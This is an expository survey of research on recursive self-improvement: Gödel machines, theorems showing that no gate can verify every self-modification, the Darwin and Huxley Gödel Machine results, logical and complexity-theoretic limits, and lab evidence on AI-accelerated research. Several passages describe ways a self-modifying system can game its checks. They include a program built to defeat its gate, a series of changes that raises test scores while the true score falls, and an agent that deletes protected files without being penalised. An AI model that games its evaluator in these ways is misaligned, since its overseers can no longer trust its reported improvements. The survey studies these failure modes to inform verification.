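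The note then lets the agent learn. It uses the inductive agents of Oesterheld and colleagues, which test hypotheses that promise rewards. For each pair of choices there is a hypothesis that recommends the pair and promises slightly less than its true value. The agent can't keep rejecting the hypothesis for the best pair, because the promise holds up whenever it is tested. The shortfall in what it earns therefore vanishes on average. The note treats mistakes about coordination and about the agent's own procedure in a similar way. Let $g_t$ be the amount by which the agent prefers a given modification in round $t$ to its best ordinary action, or 0 if it doesn't prefer it. The conclusion is that

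$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t \to 0.$$

The assumptions about fairness and limited modification remain. The agent's probabilities and reward estimates must also be accurate in the long run for everything relevant to the decision. The main version also assumes that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no information about its choice in another. The note offers two ways to drop this assumption. The first is to accept the best of a restricted set of policies, which may exclude the best policy overall. The second is to have the agent try every pair of ordinary choices infinitely often, though ever more rarely, and to assume that the average reward of each pair stays constant.

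In that exploration, the agent tries the ordinary action that looks the same as a modification, never the modification itself, and relies on Fine-Grained Fairness to assume that both would have the same effect. If the modification had a side effect that the ordinary action lacked, the agent would not discover it by exploring.

The average of $g_t$ can also go to zero while errors continue forever. Suppose $g_t$ is 0.5 in rounds 1, 10, 100 and so on, and 0 in all the others. After a million rounds there have been seven errors, and the average is 0.0000035. If a modification is irreversible, one such error is enough to change the agent permanently, because the agent takes whatever it rates highest, even by a tiny margin. A different agent would then face the later rounds that were supposed to bring the average down.

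The proof also uses a single set of prices to value both the changed and the unchanged agent. An agent that wanted a better reasoner as its successor would have to judge one that has its own prices, and the note leaves that case open.

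## Can a bounded system verify that a change is an improvement?

An agent that might replace its own program has to judge whether the new version would be better, but it usually can't work out everything that version would do. It needs a gate, a procedure that always halts and either accepts or rejects a proposed change. A gate can require a proof that the change is an improvement, or it can run tests and accept the change if the scores go up.

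### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that rewrites its own program only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial program has two parts. One is a problem solver, such as a standard learning algorithm, which deals with the environment and need not be very good. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites of any part of the program, including the proof searcher itself.

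The searcher starts from axioms that describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory, what the initial program is, what the designer knows about the environment, and which events bring rewards or penalties. The axioms also define the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life. Computing time, including time spent searching for proofs, counts against this total. A program can contain a complete description of itself without circularity, since some programs can print their own text.

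The machine can also use observations in its proofs. If a calculation leaves a certain number in memory at step 7,775,555, the machine can add that fact as a theorem instead of deriving it from its initial state. As Schmidhuber notes, running a program is sometimes the fastest way to find out what it outputs.

The searcher finds proofs by running small programs that write them, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. Suppose the programming language has ten instructions. A program of six instructions then gets about a millionth of the time, so if it needs 1,000 steps to write its proof, the search will take up to about two billion steps. If the program were 20 instructions long, the search could take millions of years at a billion steps per second.

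Along with a proof, the machine needs a second program that would carry out the rewrite. It hands over control to that program when it has proved, for some time $t_1$ in the near future, that

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switch}=1),\,\mathit{Env}(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switch}=0),\,\mathit{Env}(t_1)\big].$$

Here $s(t_1)$ is the machine's state, $\mathit{Env}(t_1)$ is the state of the environment, and $u$ is the utility function. The formula compares the machine's state at $t_1$ if it switches to the rewrite with its state at $t_1$ if it does not. If $t_1$ has passed by the time the machine has checked the theorem, the machine does not switch.

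A machine that does not switch keeps searching, so the value of not switching includes the rewrites it would find later. Suppose never changing its program would be worth 50, and the machine has found a rewrite that is worth 60 but would end the search. If it would soon find another rewrite worth 80, then not switching is worth nearly 80, which is more than 60, so the inequality for the present rewrite is false.

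Schmidhuber calls the Gödel machine's changes to itself "globally optimal". He proves that, for any utility function the axioms can express, running a rewrite the machine accepts has a higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one. The new program may still not be the best one for the machine. For example, the machine can accept a rewrite worth 60 when one worth 100 exists, if the searcher would never find the better one. The theorem also does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a useful rewrite.

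The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but what they imply about rewrites must also be true. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms is that the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. If the environment did not give this reward, the axioms could still be consistent, but the machine might prove that a harmful rewrite was useful.

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine must ignore any useful rewrite of its own code that it cannot prove useful. Because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, there may be no proof, and Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the machine could never prove any rewrite useful. In other cases a proof exists, but finding it would take longer than the machine has. Some proofs are easy. Suppose the initial problem solver is AIXI*tl*, which has an enormously long set-up phase, and the environment gives a reward for each press of a lever. A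 short proof might then show that the machine should skip the set-up and start pressing.

Schmidhuber also suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the small overhead. The Löbian obstacle makes this harder than he suggests. A faster searcher is useful because it finds rewrites sooner, so the machine has to prove that those rewrites will be worth having, and it cannot in general prove that whatever the new searcher proves is true.

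### A change that is good only if the gate rejects it

A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a bad rewrite, but it misses some good ones. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov et al., 2026) proves that any fully automatic gate for rewrites that has to handle all possible programs must either accept some bad rewrites or miss some good ones.

Suppose a program's score $J$ is 1 if it stops on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Replacing program $p$ with program $q$ is an improvement if $J(q) > J(p)$. A gate, which accepts or rejects proposed replacements, is sound if it accepts only improvements and complete if it accepts all of them. Either property is easy to achieve alone, because a gate that rejects everything is sound and a gate that accepts everything is complete.

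Rice's theorem, from 1953, already implies that no gate can be both. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. This applies to the score because, for any program $M$ and input $w$, we can write a new program that runs $M$ on $w$ and then outputs 1. The new program scores 1 exactly when $M$ halts on $w$, so a program that could calculate every score would solve the halting problem.

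Moser and colleagues go further and construct a change that defeats any given gate $V$. They rely on Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem. For any mechanical way of transforming the texts of programs, the theorem guarantees that some program computes the same thing before and after the transformation. In practice, this means that a program can use its own text. Let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so $J(p)=0$. Let $q$ be a program that runs the gate on the proposal to replace $p$ with $q$, and then does the opposite of what the gate's answer calls for:

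$$q(0) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } V \text{ accepts } q,\\ 1 & \text{if } V \text{ rejects } q.\end{cases}$$

The gate always halts, so there are only two cases:

- If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and $J(q)=0$. The gate has accepted a change that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and $J(q)=1$. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

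The same argument works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues present it as a formal version of a familiar problem, in which a system that can predict its evaluator learns to satisfy the evaluator instead of the goal. The theorem shows that $q$ exists, but not that a system trying to improve itself would ever propose it.

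### Searching, flipping coins and setting limits

Finding one improvement in a list that contains one would be an easier task for the gate than judging every proposal correctly. Moser and colleagues prove that no search procedure that always halts can find an improvement in every such list, even if it can read the text of the program that generates the list.

For any such procedure, they construct a list with a new program $q$ in first place and copies of $p$ everywhere else. Program $q$ runs the search procedure on this list and outputs 0 if the procedure picks $q$ and 1 otherwise. If the procedure picks $q$, then $q$ is not an improvement on $p$. If it doesn't, $q$ is the only improvement on the list, and the procedure has missed it.

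Random choices do not help either. Suppose a gate flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong answer with a probability of at most one third. An ordinary program could run the gate on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority answer. For example, if the gate uses ten flips and accepts a change in 700 of the 1,024 sequences, the program accepts it too. This program would be a sound and complete gate, which cannot exist.

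Moser and colleagues point out that the program that defeats the gate would still exist even if a designer kept the gate's code secret to stop anyone from writing that program. They add that a proposer could learn to predict the gate from its past decisions. Their theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, because a person's answers are not the output of a known program.

The guarantees hold again if there are limits on the number of proposals, the time to generate each one, and the time to evaluate it. Let $J_T(p)$ be 1 if $p$ outputs 1 within $T$ steps, and 0 otherwise. The gate can then run all the proposals and return the first that scores higher than the current program. This gate is sound, and it finds an improvement whenever one exists within the limits. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them in advance.

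The program $q$ that did the opposite of what the gate's answer called for is now harmless. Suppose every program gets one minute. The gate has to run $q$ for $q$'s full minute, so $q$ cannot finish running the gate within that minute. It runs out of time before it gets the gate's answer, and it scores 0.

### A rising test score and a falling true score

A time limit lets a bounded system verify improvements by changing what counts as an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that every change in a series can raise the time-limited score while lowering the true score.

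For example, suppose there are six tasks and a program has 60 seconds for each. The true score counts every task the program would eventually solve, and the test score counts only those it solves in time. The first program solves all six tasks but takes 90 seconds on each. Each change makes the program solve one of these tasks immediately, but it can no longer solve another.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Test score | True score |
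|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p_0$ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| $p_1$ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| $p_2$ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $p_3$ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that compares test scores accepts all three changes, although the last program solves only half as many tasks as the first. None of the programs is designed to fool the gate or uses its own text. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit. With 100 seconds per task, the four programs would score 6, 5, 4 and 3, making the decline obvious. Moser and colleagues do not establish how quickly the true score could fall if the system adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

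The damage is limited in this model because any task solved in time also counts as solved, so the true score can never be lower than the test score. With real tests, the true score can be lower if a program can pass them without solving the problem they were meant to measure.

### Do these results rule out verified self-improvement?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, draws the much stronger conclusion that an algorithm can certify that a system will stay safe only if the system has stopped changing what it computes, and so is no longer general.

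The main theorem concerns a safety property $P$ and a rule $\Phi$ that turns each program $x$ into its next version, $\Phi(x)$. It states that no program can decide, for every $x$, whether

$$x \text{ has } P \iff \Phi(x) \text{ has } P.$$

The theorem has three conditions. What $\Phi(x)$ computes must depend only on what $x$ computes. A program that never outputs anything must lack $P$ both before and after the change. At least one program with $P$ must lose it when changed. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property that $x$ and $\Phi(x)$ either both have $P$ or both lack it.

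Gumbau Mezquita infers that, under these conditions, no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will still be safe after its next change. This does not follow, as the paper's own example shows. In that example, $P$ is the property of giving an output on every input, and the change makes a program give no output on any input except 0, so every program with $P$ loses it. An algorithm that always predicts "no longer safe" is therefore right about every system known to be safe. The theorem holds in this example only because no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has $P$ before the change.

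The inference is correct for some other rules. Let $P$ be the property of outputting 1 on input 0, and suppose the change replaces a program's answer to input 0 with its answer to input 1. Predicting whether a program will still have $P$ after the change then requires deciding whether an arbitrary program outputs 1 on input 1, which is undecidable.

But a designer can choose a different rule, under which no permitted change affects the answer to input 0. $P$ then survives every change, even if the system keeps changing its answers to all other inputs forever. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that the theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small, fixed set of changes, but thinks such a system would lose some capacity for self-improvement. That loss is real, but such a system still changes what it computes, so the conclusion about generality is too strong.

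Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a verifier checks finitely many inputs at each stage and accepts any system that gets them all right, there is a system that it wrongly accepts at every stage. If the verifier checks inputs 0 to $t$ at stage $t$, the system answers those correctly and all others wrongly. This is a good reason to distrust a perfect test record. The paper extends the point to every verifier that halts, because none can inspect infinitely many inputs. However, a verifier that reads the program's text does not need to inspect every input. For example, if the program's only instruction is to output 1 whatever the input, a short proof covers every input.

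*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines general intelligence relative to a family of tasks, a probability distribution over them, a performance measure and a resource budget. Majumdar uses Rice's theorem to argue that no program can decide which agents are generally intelligent in this sense, and concludes that recursive self-improvement is "ill-posed" if it depends on a system certifying its own or its successor's generality.

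Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that never stop, whereas Majumdar's agents have to stay within a budget. If there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, a program can run an agent on all of them and compute its score. With infinitely many tasks the question may still be undecidable, but this needs a separate proof. An estimate may also be good enough, and running the agent on 10,000 tasks drawn at random would usually give its success rate to within one percentage point. A system can improve itself by relying on such estimates, or by making only the changes it can prove useful, without a procedure that gives the right answer for every possible agent.

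### Programs built to be verifiable

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, meaning that its outputs always satisfy a given standard. But they propose building systems from parts already proved to be aligned, using only operations that preserve alignment.

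Melo and colleagues also require that every system halt. A program could then, in principle, check the system on every possible input. This is feasible for inputs of 20 bits, of which there are about a million, but not for inputs of 300 bits, of which there are about $10^{90}$. They therefore suggest filtering the outputs. A judge function checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a fixed output that is known to pass. Every output then meets the judge's standard, whatever the model inside the filter does, as long as the model halts. An agent that calls a language model in a loop may never halt, even if each call does, so they would limit the total number of steps.

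A self-modifying system could use this method by replacing the model any number of times while keeping the filter fixed. But the filter does not establish that a new model is better than the old one. If the judge rejected everything the new model produced, the system would be perfectly aligned but would always give the same default answer. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge function is the main practical difficulty, and that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but does not ensure that the system is aligned or that the check is computationally feasible.

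Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking one finite system does not give a guarantee for all finite systems. The objection relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no program can list all the sentences true in every finite structure. Melo and colleagues do not need such a list, because they want guarantees only for the systems their method produces. The objection matters more if a system can change itself into one outside that class, because the original guarantee would no longer apply.

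Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes letting a system make any change to itself that comes with a proof. A small trusted program checks the proof, so anyone, including a language model, can propose the change. Amin has built an example in which the system is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The interpreter's rule for applying a function to its arguments is ordinary data, so a running program can propose changes to it. Each change requires a proof that the new interpreter is a conservative extension of the original, which roughly means that it can do new things but must preserve existing behaviour.

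In the original interpreter, the expression `(2 3 4)` has no useful meaning, because 2 is not a function. One proposed change makes it mean "multiply 2 by 3 and 4". The gate accepts this change, so `(2 3 4)` now gives 24, while `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. Another proposal would double every numerical result. The gate rejects it because no proof exists that it is a conservative extension. The system can also change the gate's requirements, but only through another gate one level up.

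Amin's gate can therefore protect a property through any number of changes. Like the filter, it does not measure improvement, since a conservative extension may be useless. It would also reject a change that corrected a wrong result, because the corrected interpreter would no longer behave like the original.

A gate could instead require a proof that the new program is better. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many improvements, even by their simple score. Proving that $q$ improves on $p$ requires proving that $q$ outputs 1 and that $p$ does not. A record of $q$'s run is enough to prove that it outputs 1, but if $p$ runs forever, there may be no proof that it never does.

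If the current program is known to output 0, however, a record of the new program's run is enough to prove an improvement, and every improvement has such a record. The program that did the opposite of what the gate called for then causes no problem. If it queries the gate about itself without supplying a record, the gate rejects it, so it outputs 1. A record of that run is a valid proof of improvement, and the gate can accept the program when it is resubmitted with that record. This works only because the score depends on a single input. If an improvement had to be correct on infinitely many inputs, no record of finitely many runs would prove it.

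### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. Even adding a tool for testing code, which sounds helpful, might make a language model perform worse if it works better with a different set-up. They therefore replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. The agent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and writes it into its own code. The resulting agent then takes a coding test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Agents with high scores and few offspring are more likely to become parents, but every agent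 in the archive has some chance.

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks an agent to fix problems in existing Python software, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents gave themselves better editing tools and better ways of handling long inputs. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the self-modifications, and the language model itself did not change.

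The full system did better than two simpler versions. In one, the original agent made all the changes, so an agent that got better at coding never used its new skill to modify itself. The other had no archive, and each agent modified the latest version. The archive also makes a bad change less dangerous than in a Gödel machine, because the parent survives and the search can return to it. However, the agents could not change how the archive worked or how the system chose parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that later systems, including Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026).

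In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* by correlating each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was only 0.285 on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 0.383 on Polyglot.

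The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore chooses parents by the combined test results of an agent and all its descendants. Suppose agent A passes 7 of its 10 tests, but its descendants pass only 11 of 40. Agent B passes 4 of 10, and its descendants pass 26 of 40. A has the better score, but B's family has passed 60% of its tests and A's only 36%, so the system is more likely to modify B again. With this measure, the correlations rose to 0.778 and 0.626. (To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues left out the branch containing the best descendant when they calculated the family's record.)

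Wang and colleagues also prove that a system could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if it knew the exact expected quality of each agent's best descendant. But they assume that only the final agent matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. Schmidhuber's machine has only one lifetime, and every step of its search uses up part of it. The theorem therefore leaves out the limits on reasoning that make the original problem hard. It also requires exact knowledge of a quantity that the family's test record only estimates.

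Wang and colleagues compared the systems directly. Each system started from the same agent, used the same language models, and had up to 800 test runs. The comparison also included SICA, an earlier self-improving coding agent, which repeatedly ran into errors on the SWE-bench tasks.

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
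| SICA | 50.0% | not completed | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The saving in computer time is large, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine leads the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two of 60 SWE-bench tasks. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same tasks guided the search, so the winner's score is probably too high because of selection error.

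Wang and colleagues therefore tested the winning agent on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 tasks that the two sets share. Of the remaining 207 tasks, the starting agent solved 72 (34.8%) and the winner solved 83 (40.1%). SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 82 (39.6%) with the same language model. The improvement carried over to unseen problems, but the only evidence that the winner is better than SWE-agent is a one-task lead.

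All these scores are from 2025 or early 2026, and developers have since released much stronger language models, so the scores are a poor guide to what such systems can do now. The tests also covered only coding. An agent that got better at fixing software but also started deleting files it was supposed to leave alone could still earn a higher score and more offspring, as long as no test depended on those files.

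## What do these models imply about the pace and limits of recursive self-improvement?

In 1965 I. J. Good made the now-classic argument for an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and machine intelligence would soon far exceed human intelligence. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces today's interest in recursive self-improvement to Good.

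In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers broke the argument into three premises: there will be AI as capable as a human; soon after that, there will be AI somewhat more capable than any human; and after that, there will be AI that far surpasses people. Each premise allows for exceptions, such as a war or a decision to stop. The last one depends on the assumption that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if every system can build a successor 10% more capable than itself, the fiftieth successor is about 117 times as capable as the original.

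Limits on verification do not rule out recursive self-improvement, because a system can improve itself without a test that judges every possible change correctly. Some critics think that mathematics does rule it out, and logic and complexity theory provide stronger arguments for their view.

### Finite chains of endorsement

The argument from logic comes from *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019). The paper's agents do nothing but list the facts they know, forever, and it ranks them by the ordinals they can recognise. Ordinals continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on is $\omega$, which is followed by $\omega+1$, $\omega+2$ and, after infinitely many more, $\omega\cdot 2$.

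A program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and one that prints only programs standing for ordinals stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of those ordinals. So a program that prints a program for 0 stands for 1, and a program that forever prints programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on stands for $\omega$. An agent's intelligence level is the smallest ordinal larger than all the ordinals whose programs it recognises as standing for ordinals.

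Now suppose a parent knows that everything its child knows is true, and for any kind of statement also knows a program that lists which ones the child knows. Alexander calls this total endorsement and proves that the parent must rank above the child:

1. The parent knows a program $L$ that lists every program the child recognises as standing for an ordinal.
2. The parent knows that the child is right about all of them.
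3. The parent can therefore tell that $L$ prints only programs that stand for ordinals, which means that $L$ stands for an ordinal too.
4. The ordinal of $L$ is larger than any the child recognises.

Every descending sequence of ordinals ends, so no chain in which each agent totally endorses the next can go on forever. Proof-based agents that can trust only successors with weaker axioms run out of successors in much the same way.

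Alexander applies this to machines that design machines. A designer presumably knows its successor's code and has made sure that the successor believes no mathematical falsehoods. It would then totally endorse the successor and so rank above it, which suggests that no machine could design a more intelligent one. Alexander concludes only that an intelligence explosion is "not a foregone conclusion". Alexander also notes that the theorem would not apply if two machines each wrote half of a successor's code and kept that half secret, because neither would know the whole program.

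Even for these agents, a finite chain can be long, because the theorem sets no limit on the number of generations. A chain that starts at $\omega$ can drop to a billion and then take a billion more steps to reach 0.

The argument also relies heavily on idealised knowers, which are logically omniscient, never know anything false and have unlimited time. It therefore ignores speed. Suppose a machine builds a successor that reasons exactly as it does but a million times as fast. Given unlimited time, both would list the same facts, so they have the same level, and the theorem implies that the first cannot totally endorse the second. But the successor does a year of the first machine's reasoning in about half a minute, which is the kind of improvement a resource-bounded designer wants.

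A real designer also has good evidence, but not knowledge, that its successor is truthful. Suppose tests make the designer 99% sure that all the successor's mathematical beliefs are true. The designer can then be 99% sure that $L$ stands for an ordinal, but it doesn't know this, so $L$ doesn't raise the designer's level. The proof therefore fails at the second step and doesn't rule out a successor that ranks higher.

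A weaker limit does apply to how far ahead the first designer in a chain can vouch for its successors. If each designer is 99% sure that its own successor is truthful, and the failures are independent, the first designer can be only about 37% sure that the first hundred successors are all truthful. This doesn't limit the chain's length, because later designers can run new tests.

### Hard problems and the cost of proofs

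The argument from complexity theory is that a self-improving system would soon meet problems where its gains in speed made hardly any difference. Many planning and design problems are NP-hard, so no efficient program can solve every case of them unless P = NP, and the known methods can take exponential time. If a search takes $2^n$ steps for a problem of size $n$, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle problems only about 10 units larger.

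Settling for an approximate answer does not always help. Suppose an engineer wants to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A fast method always achieves at least 87.8% of the best possible number. The Unique Games Conjecture implies that guaranteeing 88% on every network is NP-hard, and it has similar consequences for many other problems. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that the value of either fixes the value of the other. It states that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles where some solution satisfies nearly all the rules from puzzles where no solution satisfies more than a tiny fraction. OpenAI released an AI-produced proof of the conjecture in October 2026, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*.

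These results show that any efficient method will do badly on some networks, but not that it will do badly on the networks an engineer has. For example, if a network can be divided into two groups so that every link crosses between them, a program can find the division quickly by putting one point in the first group, that point's neighbours in the second, their neighbours in the first, and so on.

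AI developers already work with problems that are hard in the worst case. In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a neural network with just three units can fit a given set of examples. Developers nonetheless train networks with billions of parameters. They only need a network better than the last one, not the best possible one, and they can try another design if one is difficult to train. People face the same worst cases as machines, so worst-case theorems give no reason to expect progress to stop near the human level. Nor can these theorems rule out an intelligence explosion, because that would require showing that the problems AI developers typically meet get harder faster than AI speeds up the work on them.

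Worst-case estimates have also poorly predicted how long it takes to find proofs. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine could need millions of years to find a useful proof, but language models find long proofs much sooner because they try promising steps first. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the conjecture as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

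Ten more major results came in August, which Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, credits to another internal OpenAI model. One was a hardness result for approximating the nearest point of a many-dimensional grid. Another settled a question about quantum games that the complexity theorist Henry Yuen had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) writes of the newly solved problems, "I feel their importance in my bones". By November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) was reporting in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

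The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture came with a formal version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Checking a formal proof is fast no matter how a model found it, so a gate that requires proofs is more practical than the older estimates suggest. But these successes don't show how much computing power finding a proof typically takes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying that the company also tried other major problems without success. The 88 hours is elapsed time, so we can't tell from it how much computing power the model used.

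Reducing the compute needed for proof search doesn't help when no proof exists, as with the Löbian obstacle. A claim such as "this change will make the system more useful" also usually lacks the exact statement that a mathematical conjecture has.

### What sets the pace

None of the agent models gives a rate of improvement. The theorems about logical inductors and Gödel machines don't guarantee results by any particular time, and a "step" in the tiling theorems could last any amount of time.

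The pace depends on how much progress a given amount of research produces, how much computing power is available, and how long the experiments take. Suppose the first generation of a system takes 12 months to develop, and every generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes $w$ times as much work as the one before, the first ten take

$$12\sum_{k=0}^{9}\left(\frac{w}{2}\right)^{k} \text{ months.}$$

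If $w = 1.5$, the second generation takes 9 months, the third takes less than 7, and all ten together take less than four years. If $w = 3$, the second takes 18 months, the third takes 27, and all ten together take 113 years. Each generation speeds up research by the same factor in both cases, but the work gets harder more slowly than research speeds up in the first case and more quickly in the second.

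With $w = 1.5$, the total time stays under four years however many generations follow, which is what an explosion means mathematically. If each generation also needs a three-month training run that nobody can shorten, ten generations take a little over six years, and no later generation can take less than three months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall pace.

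### Evidence from AI companies

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company had added to its systems as of May, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Human review also became a new bottleneck as engineers produced more code, an example of Amdahl's law.

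The eightfold figure is hard to convert into a research speed. Thomas Kwa has argued that if work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only so far. If that other work used to take half an engineer's time, even instant coding would only double the output. The eightfold increase therefore suggests that the other work has also sped up, or that engineers now write more code for each useful result, for example by testing ideas they would once have dropped.

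Anthropic finds that Claude is strongest when someone else has set the goal. In one test, a model has to speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

Anthropic's evidence about research judgement is weaker. It asked models what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A Claude model that could see how each session ended judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But at another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, it judged the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

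Nevertheless, according to Patel, Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes this share as a public measure of how far AI is building its own next version.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders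 cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

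1. Progress comes from better software and from more computing power for training. If the two used to contribute equally and only software has sped up, software progress must have tripled to double the total. Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If they matter equally and the supply of computing power has not changed, labour must have sped up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
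3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough guess is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times, which fits this estimate, although people often overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimate also depends heavily on labour's share of software progress. If that share were a third instead of half, tripling progress would take 27 times the labour instead of 9.

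Cotra's third step shows why a doubling in the pace of progress isn't yet an explosion. If AI multiplied researchers' output by a fixed amount and then stopped improving, progress would speed up at first, then slow as ideas became harder to find. Acceleration continues only if AI's contribution keeps growing faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That is evidence against an early slowdown, but it covers only a short period at one company.

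### Disagreement about what comes next

Most of the measured gains are on tasks where a program can check the result. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between these tasks and open-ended ones. They take recursive self-improvement seriously but think most evaluations of it test the wrong kind of work. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. METR found a similar gap in November. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

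Patel accepts that AI has made most progress on problems with checkable answers but thinks this will be enough for AI research. Mathematicians want new concepts and theories, whereas AI companies mainly want methods that make training more efficient or models smarter, which they can test for. Anthropic similarly says that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Patel therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030.

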